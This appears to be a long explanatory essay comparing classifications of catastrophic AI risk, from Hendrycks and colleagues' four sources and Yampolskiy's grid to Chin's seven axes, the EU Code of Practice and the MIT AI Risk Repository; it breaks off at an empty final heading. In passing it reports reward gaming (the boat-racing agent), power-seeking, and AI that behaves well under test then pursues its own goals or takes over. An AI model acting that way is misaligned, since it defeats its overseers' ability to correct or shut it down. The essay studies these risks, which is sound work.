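Malicious use means people deliberately using AI to cause widespread harm. When many people have access to a dangerous technology, a single one of them can cause a disaster. The main hazard Hendrycks and colleagues describe is an engineered pandemic. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens, and expect AI assistants to make that number many times larger. The cost of making DNA to order had also been halving about every 15 months, which would cut it by a factor of 256 in a decade. Their remedies include restricting access to the most dangerous models, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, improving the detection of misuse, and making developers legally liable.

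Malicious use also covers governments and companies that use AI to entrench their own power. This complicates the remedies, because limiting powerful AI to a few trusted groups would hinder terrorists but might help a dictator. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want any such control to be democratically accountable, with as little surveillance as possible.

In an AI race, competition leads countries or companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A military leader who expects a 99% chance of losing a war might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid defeat. If two rivals each took an independent 10% risk, the total risk would be 19%. One hazard is a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to a false alarm and to each other before people can intervene. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, and an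 automated system might have retaliated. The remedies are mostly collective and include safety regulations that bind every competitor, international agreements with verification, and perhaps public control of general-purpose AI through a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Organizational risks are accidents that come from the complexity of AI and of the organizations that build it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a critical valve was closed. Engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands modern AI systems. At OpenAI, researchers cleaning up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model, which learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. A similar mistake with a more powerful system, or an accidental leak of one, could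 be catastrophic. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend outside "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, internal audits, a chief risk officer, gradual releases and strong information security. They also want companies to show that a system will be safe before training it, and to assign at least 30% of their research scientists to safety.

An AI system could go rogue in several ways. It may find a loophole in the measure its designers use as a stand-in for what they want. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The AI circled through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. A system's goals could also change over time, or it could seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The most worrying hazard is deception, in which a system behaves well during tests and pursues its own goals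 once people depend on it too much to shut it down. The proposed remedies are more technical than those for the other risks, and include research into making models honest, understanding their internal workings and removing hidden abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an off-switch shared by the major powers, and would keep AI out of settings where shutting it down would be extremely disruptive.

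### Yampolskiy's grid

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the causes behind malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, respectively. For this they cite a 2016 workshop paper that had already appeared online a year earlier. In it, Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how an AI system becomes dangerous and whether this happens before or after deployment (its release into use). The two questions give eight cells:

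| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A military builds a robot soldier | Designers build in goals that conflict with human values | Scientists run a program they found in an alien signal | A system develops goals of its own as it improves itself |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the system's goal | The system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory | A system passes every test for years, then tries to take over |

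The grid can separate events that look the same from outside. Suppose an AI system meant to cure cancer starts trying to cause as many cases as possible, because the sign of its goal has changed from plus to minus. A hacker might have changed the sign after release, a programmer might have mistyped it during development, or a cosmic ray might have struck the wrong part of a chip. The system would behave identically in each case, but the precautions against these causes are, respectively, better security, more careful checking of code, and hardware that corrects its own errors.

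The causes that Hendrycks and colleagues list only loosely match Yampolskiy's columns. His "environment" column covers miscellaneous causes in a system's surroundings, and none of its examples involves competition. An AI race is a different kind of cause, which is presumably why Hendrycks and colleagues added the word "structural". They also separate accidental from internal causes differently. The boat-racing AI went wrong because people rewarded it for the wrong thing. Yampolskiy would count this as a design mistake, but Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under rogue AIs.

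Yampolskiy also disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about which danger matters most. Yampolskiy considers AI that people deliberately make malevolent the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because its designers can include every other kind of flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues think failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

### One maker with one intention

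Critch and Russell fault Yampolskiy's taxonomy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention, which leaves out harm caused by several companies' systems in combination. Yampolskiy does mention groups of AI systems that are safe individually but dangerous together. He puts them in the "independently" column, although the danger comes from how the systems interact.

The AI race category fills part of this gap, because competitors can cause a disaster that none of them intended, but it does not cover every harm with many contributors. In Critch and Russell's story about an algorithm that predicts arrests, nobody means any harm or is racing anyone, no single organization has had an accident, and the algorithm has not gone rogue, so the harm doesn't clearly belong to any of the four sources. The scheme is not exhaustive, but the story does not refute Hendrycks and colleagues, because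 they claim to cover only the main sources of catastrophic risk.

### What the scheme loses without timing

Hendrycks and colleagues kept a version of Yampolskiy's causes but dropped his second axis, so "malicious use" covers both sabotage during development and the hijacking of a finished system. Yampolskiy points out that a programmer, a tester or even a janitor might sabotage a system before its release. Vetting staff and checking the training data might help prevent this, but restricting customers' access would not. After release, the threat comes from hackers and users who give harmful orders, so access controls and monitoring become more important.

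Timing matters for accidents too. A developer who finds a mistake before release can retrain the system. After release, the developer may be unable to withdraw it because other people may depend on it or have copied it. Hendrycks and colleagues account for this by recommending gradual releases and evidence of safety before training, but their four headings alone don't show that timing matters.

Yampolskiy's version of the axis also has problems. He acknowledges that dangerous properties may enter both before and after deployment, and that the two stages become very hard to tell apart when a system keeps improving itself. For such systems, he suggests asking whether they have reached human-level ability. A system that passes its tests for years before trying to take over is especially hard to classify. He places it after deployment, but it may have acquired its aims during training and hidden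 them since. The axis would be clearer if it recorded when the danger arose separately from when the harm occurred.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), which combines many earlier classifications, also keeps the distinction. Its list of causes started from Yampolskiy's taxonomy because that taxonomy was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. The repository would classify using a language model to write fake political news as deliberate harm after deployment.

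### One question or four

Hendrycks and colleagues call their four causes "proximate", meaning immediate. This suits a terrorist attack or a rogue AI. An AI race is usually further back, since it leads somebody to release an unsafe system, and the system then does the harm. The four sources seem to answer different questions:

| Source | Question |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Does anyone intend to cause harm? |
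| AI race | Does competition push people into taking risks? |
| Organizational risks | Does the developer have poor safety practices? |
| Rogue AIs | Does the system pursue goals its makers did not want? |

Answering yes or no to each question gives 16 combinations. Only four of these have a single yes, while 11 have two or more. (The remaining one has none, like the story about predicting arrests.)

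Even the paper's stories mix the risk categories. In the story about organizational risks, a chief risk officer warns that a company's next model could help hackers. The other executives overrule the warning, and one points out that competitors have done much less about safety. Terrorists later use a model from the company to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The story therefore includes malicious use and some competition as well as a poor safety culture. Hendrycks and colleagues put it under organizational risks mainly because they want readers to notice what the company could have done differently.

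The four sources answer a single question if that question is where people should intervene. This is close to how the paper introduces them, as sources of risk that "warrant intervention". On this reading, someone could place the same disaster under two or three headings without misusing the scheme, so counting the risks under each heading would reveal little about which source is most important.

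### Whether racing belongs beside the other three

Racing may be better described as a cause of the other three sources of risk than as a fourth source. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter lists race dynamics apart from its three causes of harm, as a "risk amplifier" that makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe. It also counts accidents and corporate indifference as amplifiers, so organizational risks are not a separate cause of harm in its scheme either. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly separates risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", which it defines as conditions that contribute to several risks, and racing fits that definition well.

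Much of the evidence from Hendrycks and colleagues supports this view. Ford, facing foreign competition, developed the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Competition might also produce rogue AIs. A system that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it may earn more money, and other companies may copy it.

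However, Hendrycks and colleagues cite three disasters that, in their view, involved little competitive pressure: the explosion of the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl accident, and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people. These cases show that organizational failure is more than a symptom of racing, but they do not make the two equal categories.

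A stronger argument is that racing could lead to catastrophe even without the other three sources. As in the story of the production web, competition might push companies to hand more and more work to AI. People could gradually lose the skills to run their own society, even if every system did its job and every company followed good safety practices. Grey and Segerie also have a category for this kind of dependence, which they classify as a systemic risk. The main difference is that they name the category after the outcome rather than the pressure that produced it.

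Racing has a practical claim to its own category because it needs its own remedies. A company can appoint a chief risk officer on its own, but it cannot end a race alone. Someone who looked only for malicious people, careless companies and badly designed systems might never consider a treaty. A separate list of factors that amplify risks could serve the same purpose if policymakers read it as carefully as the list of risks.

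The remedies do not divide as neatly as this argument suggests, since better information security would prevent both accidental leaks and model theft. Some remedies may even work against each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably did what its user wanted would be more useful to a terrorist. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and recommend combining alignment with good governance and with methods for controlling AI systems. Separate categories make such conflicts easier to see, but only if people check how a remedy for one source of risk affects the others.

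### Two later lists

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divide similar ground differently. The table matches their categories approximately to the four sources:

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use |
| AI race | Structural risks | No category, though systemic risks include some possible effects |
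| Organizational risks | Partly mistakes | Partly malfunctions |
| Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Malfunctions |

The DeepMind paper defines misuse more narrowly than Hendrycks and colleagues define malicious use. For Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, misuse occurs when a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. If a government built its own AI system to suppress dissent, it would be both user and developer, so the harm would not go against the developer's intent. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this malicious use, but it seems to fall outside all four of DeepMind's areas.

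Structural risks include more than AI races, because interactions can be harmful without involving competition. The story about predicting arrests, which had no clear place among the four sources, fits easily in this category.

The two schemes differ most on accidents. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as harm that an AI system causes without realizing it will. In their example, a system running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Hendrycks and colleagues would also ask why the operator let an unreliable system run the grid. DeepMind's list has no area for poor safety practices at the developer.

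Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to contain mistakes because it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from past accidents. They differ partly because Shah and colleagues consider only harm to humanity as a whole, and Chernobyl was not on that scale. The rest of the disagreement is about whether an AI accident would stay contained. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt it would, because anyone who obtains a leaked system can copy it.

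The *International AI Safety Report 2026* combines what DeepMind calls mistakes and misalignment into one category, "malfunctions", which includes both unreliable systems, such as a chatbot that invents facts, and systems that operate outside anyone's control. This grouping helps readers see what can go wrong when nobody intends harm, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy, since unreliable systems and deceptive ones need different countermeasures.

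The report has no category for racing. Its chapter on risk management discusses the pressure to put speed before safety as one of the institutional obstacles. Its systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. These could occur without a race, for instance if everybody relied on one company's AI. The term "systemic risk" also causes confusion, because the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which could include a terrorist attack.

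The contents of these categories can change while the names stay the same. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the report's 2025 edition, the systemic risks in that edition included effects on jobs, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Of these, only effects on jobs remain under that heading in the 2026 edition. That edition deliberately concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the missing topics have not necessarily become less important.

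Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews these lists and many others and finds their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". The boundaries between categories are subjective, but some of the differences between lists have practical reasons. A government has more reason than a developer such as DeepMind to give racing its own category, because a government could regulate every competitor at once and a developer cannot.

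## Describing each risk by a profile of attributes

Chin describes each risk by answering seven questions about it, rather than drawing another set of boundaries between categories. These answers form a profile, and two risks can share some attributes while differing in others. An earlier grid used two questions but still placed each example in a single cell.

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the harm. Its eight levels of power run from current narrow AI, which is skilled in a single domain, to AI that has spread across the galaxy. Its ten kinds of agency include human error, terrorism, AI with the wrong values and interactions among many agents. Turchin and Denkenberger chose power because it correlates with time, so it suggests how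 long people have to prepare. Agency suggests whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

About a third of the 80 cells contain an example. Turchin and Denkenberger report that the grid helped them find neglected risks, such as bioterrorists using narrow AI, or an AI that takes over the world and later stops working.

They accept that an accident usually combines errors at several levels, from regulators down to programmers, but argue that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate there. Their example is the 2018 Uber crash, which they took to show that the car's AI needed to get better at recognizing pedestrians. However, the car had detected the victim in time, so looking for one main cause led to the wrong remedy. This is a reason to record several attributes of a risk.

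### Chin's seven axes

Chin compares the approach to psychiatric diagnosis, where fixed categories failed to capture how complex conditions are and how much they depend on context. Some of the axes come from earlier work, including a catalogue that Chin helped to compile in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024).

| Axis | Question | Possible answers |
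|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause the harm? | Intentional, unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something people do not want, or fail at something they do want? | Competent, incompetent |
| Entity | Who or what does the harm come from? | Humans, AI, a combination |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? | Single-agent, multi-agent |
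| Linearity | Does one step lead to the next, or do feedback loops and small failures combine? | Linear, non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay mostly with those involved in the activity? | Internalized, externalized |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order, second-order |

Several of these attributes resemble axes from other schemes. Polarity is a simpler version of Critch and Krueger's multiplicity, and Chin notes that other researchers often call non-linear risks "structural".

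The last three axes are easy to confuse. If AI puts many people out of work, the unemployment is a first-order effect, and any political breakdown that follows is second-order. Pollution that harms a factory's neighbours is externalized, but it is still a first-order effect and may be linear. In a tightly optimized supply chain, a small disruption might set off feedback loops that bring down the whole chain, which would be non-linear regardless of who was harmed.

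Chin applies the axes to six risks. Three are CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyber offence, and sudden loss of control, in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over. Chin included these because leading AI companies usually test for the capabilities behind them. The other three are gradual loss of control, which builds up from many smaller disruptions; environmental risk from data centres' energy use; and geopolitical risk from countries racing to develop AI. Chin added these partly because their combinations of attributes are distinct.

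| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First-order |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First-order |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First-order |
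| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalized | First-order |
| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalized | First-order |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalized | Second-order |

Chin writes "variable" where an axis is not specifically relevant to a risk. In practice, the word covers both risks that could take different values on an axis and risks for which the value makes no difference. The entity behind a cyberattack is variable because a person or an AI system could carry one out. The competency behind environmental risk is variable because a data centre uses the same energy whether or not its models work well.

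### Attaching remedies to attributes

Chin attaches countermeasures to the attributes instead of the risks:

| Attribute | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Intentional | Check who the customers are, detect misuse, secure the model, govern it as a technology with both civilian and military uses |
| Unintentional | Improve accountability, investigate the causes of incidents |
| Competent, or caused by humans | Test models for dangerous capabilities |
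| Incompetent | Make AI systems more trustworthy |
| Caused by AI | Develop AI that does not act as an agent, make agents easier to monitor, govern their use |
| Caused by humans and AI together | Set rules for how people and AI work together |
| Multi-agent | Map how agents interact, build infrastructure for them, model threats to the whole group |
| Linear | Use traditional risk management |
| Non-linear | Analyse the system as a whole, regulate its structure |
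| Externalized | Assess effects on outsiders, design better incentives |
| Second-order | Evaluate AI in real use |

The three attributes missing from this table (single-agent, internalized and first-order) have no measures of their own.

The seven axes have 15 possible answers in total, so 15 lists of measures, one for each answer, cover every possible profile. Someone who identifies a new risk can work out its profile and collect the matching measures from the existing lists. For a biological attack, the measures include checking customers, watching for misuse and testing models for dangerous capabilities.

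The effort saved by choosing measures by attribute depends on each measure working in much the same way whatever a risk's other attributes are, which is not always true. Gradual loss of control, for example, is unintentional, so the measures against it include better accountability. But it is also multi-agent, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable when many groups contribute, as in Critch and Russell's first type of harm.

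Risks with the same profile can also need different remedies. Chin says that AI surveillance by an authoritarian regime has attributes similar to those of CBRN risk. Checking customers might stop a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen, but it would not affect a government that built its own surveillance system.

The lists also leave a gap for geopolitical risk. Chin thinks reducing this risk depends more on managing relations between countries than on how they develop AI. The listed measure closest to a treaty is governing AI as a dual-use technology, for which Chin cites research on international security agreements. But Chin lists that measure under intentional risks and classifies geopolitical risk as unintentional, so someone who followed the profile would miss the measure.

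As well as a profile, Chin gives each risk a pathway from a hazard, through an event, to the harm, and considers where people could intervene. In the biological example, a developer releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and release one. People could limit the tool's abilities at the start of this pathway or reduce the severity of a pandemic at the end. The pathway adds detail that the attributes leave out, but analysts have to work out a separate one for each scenario.

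### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The two kinds of loss of control show how much profiles can reveal, because both could end with people no longer in charge of their future:

| Axis | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Variable: the AI has only to be competent enough to carry out a disastrous plan | Unintentional |
| Competency | Competent | Competent in the summary table, variable in the text |
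| Entity | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent | Many agents |
| Linearity | Linear: the AI acts and disaster follows | Non-linear: disruptions weaken society until a critical event |
| Reach | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order | First-order | First-order in the summary table, variable in the text |

Sudden and gradual loss of control differ on four axes in the summary table, and the differences in entity, polarity and linearity matter most for remedies. It makes sense to address sudden loss of control by examining one system closely and perhaps by not building AI that acts as an agent. Gradual loss of control requires studying the interactions among many systems and institutions, even if each system seems safe.

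The pathways also call for measures at different stages. In Chin's example of sudden loss, a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones and uses them to kill everyone. Nearly all the useful measures come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of skill at automating AI research. In the gradual example, AI systems displace workers, who then cannot afford basic necessities. Early measures are difficult because people want the abilities that cause the problem, so Chin focuses mainly on later ones, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

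Chin's historical precedents are the 1973 military coup in Chile for sudden loss of control and the 2010 flash crash for gradual loss. The crash took only minutes, but Chin reasons that the market's years of moving to automated trading had made it possible.

None of the seven axes covers speed, although these two risks are named for their speed. An official who had only the profiles would not know which risk allowed years to respond. The axes also leave out whether people could reverse the damage and how severe it would be.

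### Checking the answers

Some entries in Chin's profiles are doubtful, which makes the profiles less useful. Chin classifies CBRN risk as "internalized", which Chin defines as having consequences that fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity. But the pathway for a biological attack can end in a pandemic, which would infect people with no connection to the attacker, the AI tool or its developer.

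The targets of an attack may count as involved, though that would be an odd reading of a definition based on the economic idea of costs to third parties. A pathogen would also spread well beyond its targets. Sudden loss of control has the same label, even though it leads to human extinction in Chin's pathway.

The label affects the choice of remedies. If CBRN risk were labeled "externalized", the remedies for its profile would also include assessing effects on outsiders and designing better incentives. Incentives seem relevant, since a developer whose model helped start a pandemic would suffer only a small part of the harm.

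Correcting every such entry would probably make all six risks externalized, so the axis would no longer separate any of them. Sudden loss of control would then overlap with environmental risk, because both profiles would include unintentional, first-order harm that a single competent AI causes to outsiders by a linear path.

The summary table and the text disagree on two attributes of gradual loss of control. These are probably slips, but they change the profile, which fits three combinations of attributes using the table's answers and 12 using the text's. The text seems more accurate on order, since people lose their autonomy as a result of losing their jobs, and Chin's example of a second-order effect is the consequences of mass unemployment. The answer on competency is less clear, because AI displaces workers by doing their jobs well, but the smaller disruptions that weaken society could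 include failures.

Chin acknowledges that the choice of axes is subjective and that other useful ones may be missing. Because the table is the work of a single author, it also cannot show whether different people would give the same answers for the same risk.

### Six risks in 192 cells

Six axes with two possible answers and one with three give 2⁶ × 3 = 192 cells. Only CBRN risk has a definite answer on every axis. Of the table's 42 entries, 9 are "variable", and 6 of those belong to environmental and geopolitical risk. These two risks have three variable entries each, including one on the three-answer axis, so each risk spreads over 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells.

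Profiles with many variable entries can fit risks they were not meant to describe. Google DeepMind's example of a mistake involves an overloaded power line. If the overload cut off a town's electricity, the harm would be classified as unintentional, incompetent, single-agent, linear, externalized and first-order, with AI as the entity. This classification matches Chin's profile for environmental risk on every axis.

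More definite profiles can overlap too. A deliberate cyberattack by an AI system acting alone fits both cyber offence and sudden loss of control. This overlap is informative because such an attack might be the first step in a takeover.

Together the six risks cover 31 of the 192 cells. Chin suggests that researchers explore other combinations to find new risks, as Avin and colleagues proposed for their own grid. None of the six risks falls in the quarter of the cells that combine "intentional" with "multi-agent". Such risks are plausible, since a criminal could deliberately set off a harmful reaction among many companies' AI systems. Sarao's manipulation of a market full of trading algorithms is a partial precedent.

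### Types, nature and sources in the EU Code

European regulators also describe AI risks by several attributes. The European Union's AI Act allows for codes of practice that explain how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their obligations. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), these codes should cover, among other things, the type and nature of systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources. The European Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to the most advanced models, has separate lists for the type, nature, and sources of these risks.

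| List | What it records | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Types | What the risk threatens | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| Nature | What makes the risk systemic, and how it behaves | Three essential characteristics and six contributing ones |
| Sources | What could give rise to the risk | 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies of the model, and 13 other factors such as access to tools, security and the number of users |

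The essential characteristics come from the AI Act. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The contributing characteristics are that the risk:

- increases with the model's capabilities
- increases with the model's reach
- can develop faster than people can respond
- can trigger other risks or chain reactions
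- is difficult or impossible to reverse
- lets a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm

This list includes speed and reversibility. Chin cites a draft of the list as an influence on the seven axes but did not adopt either characteristic.

A provider can choose as many entries from the three lists as apply, so the lists do not form a grid. According to the Code, the types overlap in some cases and the list of sources is not exhaustive. Some sources match the failures that Hammond and colleagues describe, including collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems. The Code treats these as tendencies of a model, although it also lists interactions with other systems as a source. None of the lists includes racing between developers.

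A provider that signs the Code agrees to follow these steps for each model it covers:

1. Use the five types to list risks that the model might pose, drawing on research, past incidents and information from the EU's AI Office.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. Decide which of them are systemic, and add four that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
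4. Develop scenarios for each systemic risk, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and go ahead only if they are.

To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the provider normally defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. If the risks are too high, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may have to delay, restrict or withdraw the model. The provider must also send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market.

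Critch and Russell's story of the stress-advice chatbot shows how the lists work together. The provider could list the danger under public health, since the Code mentions public mental health as an example. The sources would include the number of users and the model's ability to persuade, and the danger would grow with the model's reach. But a much less advanced model might give the same advice, so the provider could conclude that the risk was not specific to the most advanced capabilities and therefore not systemic. The essential characteristics exclude many of the risks that the broad list of types includes.

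The same test could exclude Chin's environmental risk, which comes from energy use. It is also unclear whether the Code covers gradual loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which fits a rogue AI better than an economy that has slowly come to depend on thousands of AI systems that follow instructions. A provider might still identify gradual loss of control as a risk to society as a whole, but the Code doesn't require every signatory to assess it.

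### The Code's legal standing in late 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they sign it or show compliance in another way. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, clarified the Code's status. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), codes of practice have "limited legal effect", and the Commission can no longer formally approve them through an implementing act. It must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its findings. Providers can rely on an adequate code to show how they comply, but signing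 it does not create a presumption of compliance.

Only harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has recognised, create that presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. For now, the Code is the main practical guide.

It matters more since the Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with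 systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations.

By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that urges the EU to go further. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check what providers declare about themselves, because the most demanding obligations depend on those declarations. Such checks matter for the three lists because the provider is the first to decide which risks are systemic.

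## Can each risk be given one place, and do classifiers agree on it?

A provider that signs the EU Code can list one risk under several types and sources, whereas Critch and Russell's tree gives every harm a single type. A scheme's structure can ensure that each user puts a risk in only one category, but not that different users choose the same one. Researchers have rarely tested whether they do.

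### Trees, grids and lists

A tree of yes-or-no questions, such as Critch and Russell's, gives each risk one place. A grid does the same if the answers on each axis cover all the possibilities and don't overlap. Yampolskiy's two stages overlap because some dangers arise both before and after deployment.

The categories in a list are usually defined separately, so they may overlap or leave gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of risk do both.

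Simple rules can fix both overlaps and gaps. Critch and Tsimerman's categories overlap, so the two authors assign each scenario to the first category that fits. Adding a category for everything else makes a list exhaustive, but that category may offer little guidance. In the laundry scheme, an "everything else" pile would have a place for a leather jacket but wouldn't tell anyone how to clean it. Critch and Russell's Type 1, which they use to guard against gaps, is partly a category of this kind.

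A scheme with a leftover category should report how many cases are in that category and why. A case may be there because no other category fits, so the scheme needs a new one. Several categories may fit, so the designer should let coders (the people who assign the categories) record more than one. Or the description may be too vague to tell, in which case the scheme may be fine and the coder needs more information. If all these cases get the same label, nobody can tell whether the scheme is at fault.

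### A database of 1,725 risks

*The AI risk repository* is the largest attempt to apply one scheme to other people's lists of risks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the database, which they first released in 2024. They published the current version in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026.

Their searches and consultations with experts found 17,288 articles. Software ranked these by likely relevance, and the reviewers stopped screening after 7,945, when the last 50 were all irrelevant. Forty-three documents met their criteria, and later recommendations added 31, for a total of 74 frameworks. These include several schemes described in earlier sections, such as *TASRA* and Hammond and colleagues' grid. Chin's seven axes were added in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

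From these frameworks the team extracted 1,725 risks and tried to classify each on three axes adapted from Yampolskiy's grid: which entity causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and when it arises. They managed this for 1,480 risks, or 86%. Of the other 245, 136 had descriptions with too little information and 87 did not meet the team's definition of a risk. The 1,480 divide as follows:

| Axis | Definite answers | "Other" | What "Other" covers |
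|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human 38%, AI 42% | 20% | People and AI interacting, or an unclear cause |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% | Harm that could be either, or intent not stated |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% | Both stages, or stage not stated |

These figures come from the supplementary tables. The main text gives 21% for "Other" on the entity axis, probably because of rounding.

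Only about half of the 1,480 risks have a definite answer on all three axes, and 8% are "Other" on every one. If vague answers were independent across axes, that share with three definite answers would be lower, at 42%. Vague answers therefore tend to occur together, which suggests that some of the descriptions are vague.

The coders recorded what each framework's author had written, without guessing what the author meant. One author wrote that the complex software used to build language models "could bring threats" but did not mention who would cause them, so the coders marked the entity as "Other". A fuller description might have named hackers. Another description covered the electricity, water and rare metals that AI systems consume. AI systems consume these both before and after deployment, so the timing would still be "Other" even with a fuller description.

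An early version of the axes had separate answers for "both" and "unclear". The team later merged them to keep three answers per axis, since most of the clearly described risks fitted one of the two main answers. This made the scheme simpler, but the published percentages no longer show how many of the leftover risks would fit a main answer if they were better described. By the test of honesty above, the Repository does well at reporting how many risks are left over, but less well at explaining why.

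The cases classed as "Other" are also spread unevenly across the team's second classification, which sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For loss of human agency and autonomy, the entity is "Other" for 50% of the risks, compared with 10% for cyberattacks and weapons. For competition between developers, the timing is "Other" for 55%. The scheme is therefore least definite about the gradual and structural risks that concern people who worry about a slow loss of control.

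Even risks of AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes are split on intent, with 52% classified as intentional, 14% as unintentional and 34% as "Other". The definition of intent probably contributes to this split. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the goal may be the AI system's or its maker's. A system could therefore intend a takeover that its developers did not expect.

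### What the list of harms leaves out

The 74 frameworks vary widely in coverage. On average they include 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none includes all 24. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in only 7% of the frameworks, and the welfare and rights of AI systems in 3% (two documents). These figures measure how often authors wrote about a subject, which is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The 1,725 risks also include many near-duplicates, because several frameworks are successive versions of the same work.

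The list of subdomains has had gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, uses a version on its website with 23 subdomains, none of them for multi-agent risks. The Repository now has one. Until it was added, a coder would have had to leave a multi-agent risk out or put it in a less suitable subdomain. A list can therefore look exhaustive until researchers start writing about a danger it doesn't cover.

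The team's three causal axes are exclusive, because a coder picks one answer on each, but the team acknowledges that its domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, fits both misinformation and malicious use. The coders still put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so later users of the database can easily assume that the categories are exclusive. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies report AI risks, adopted the subdomains partly because they were supposedly "designed to be mutually exclusive".

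### Measuring agreement

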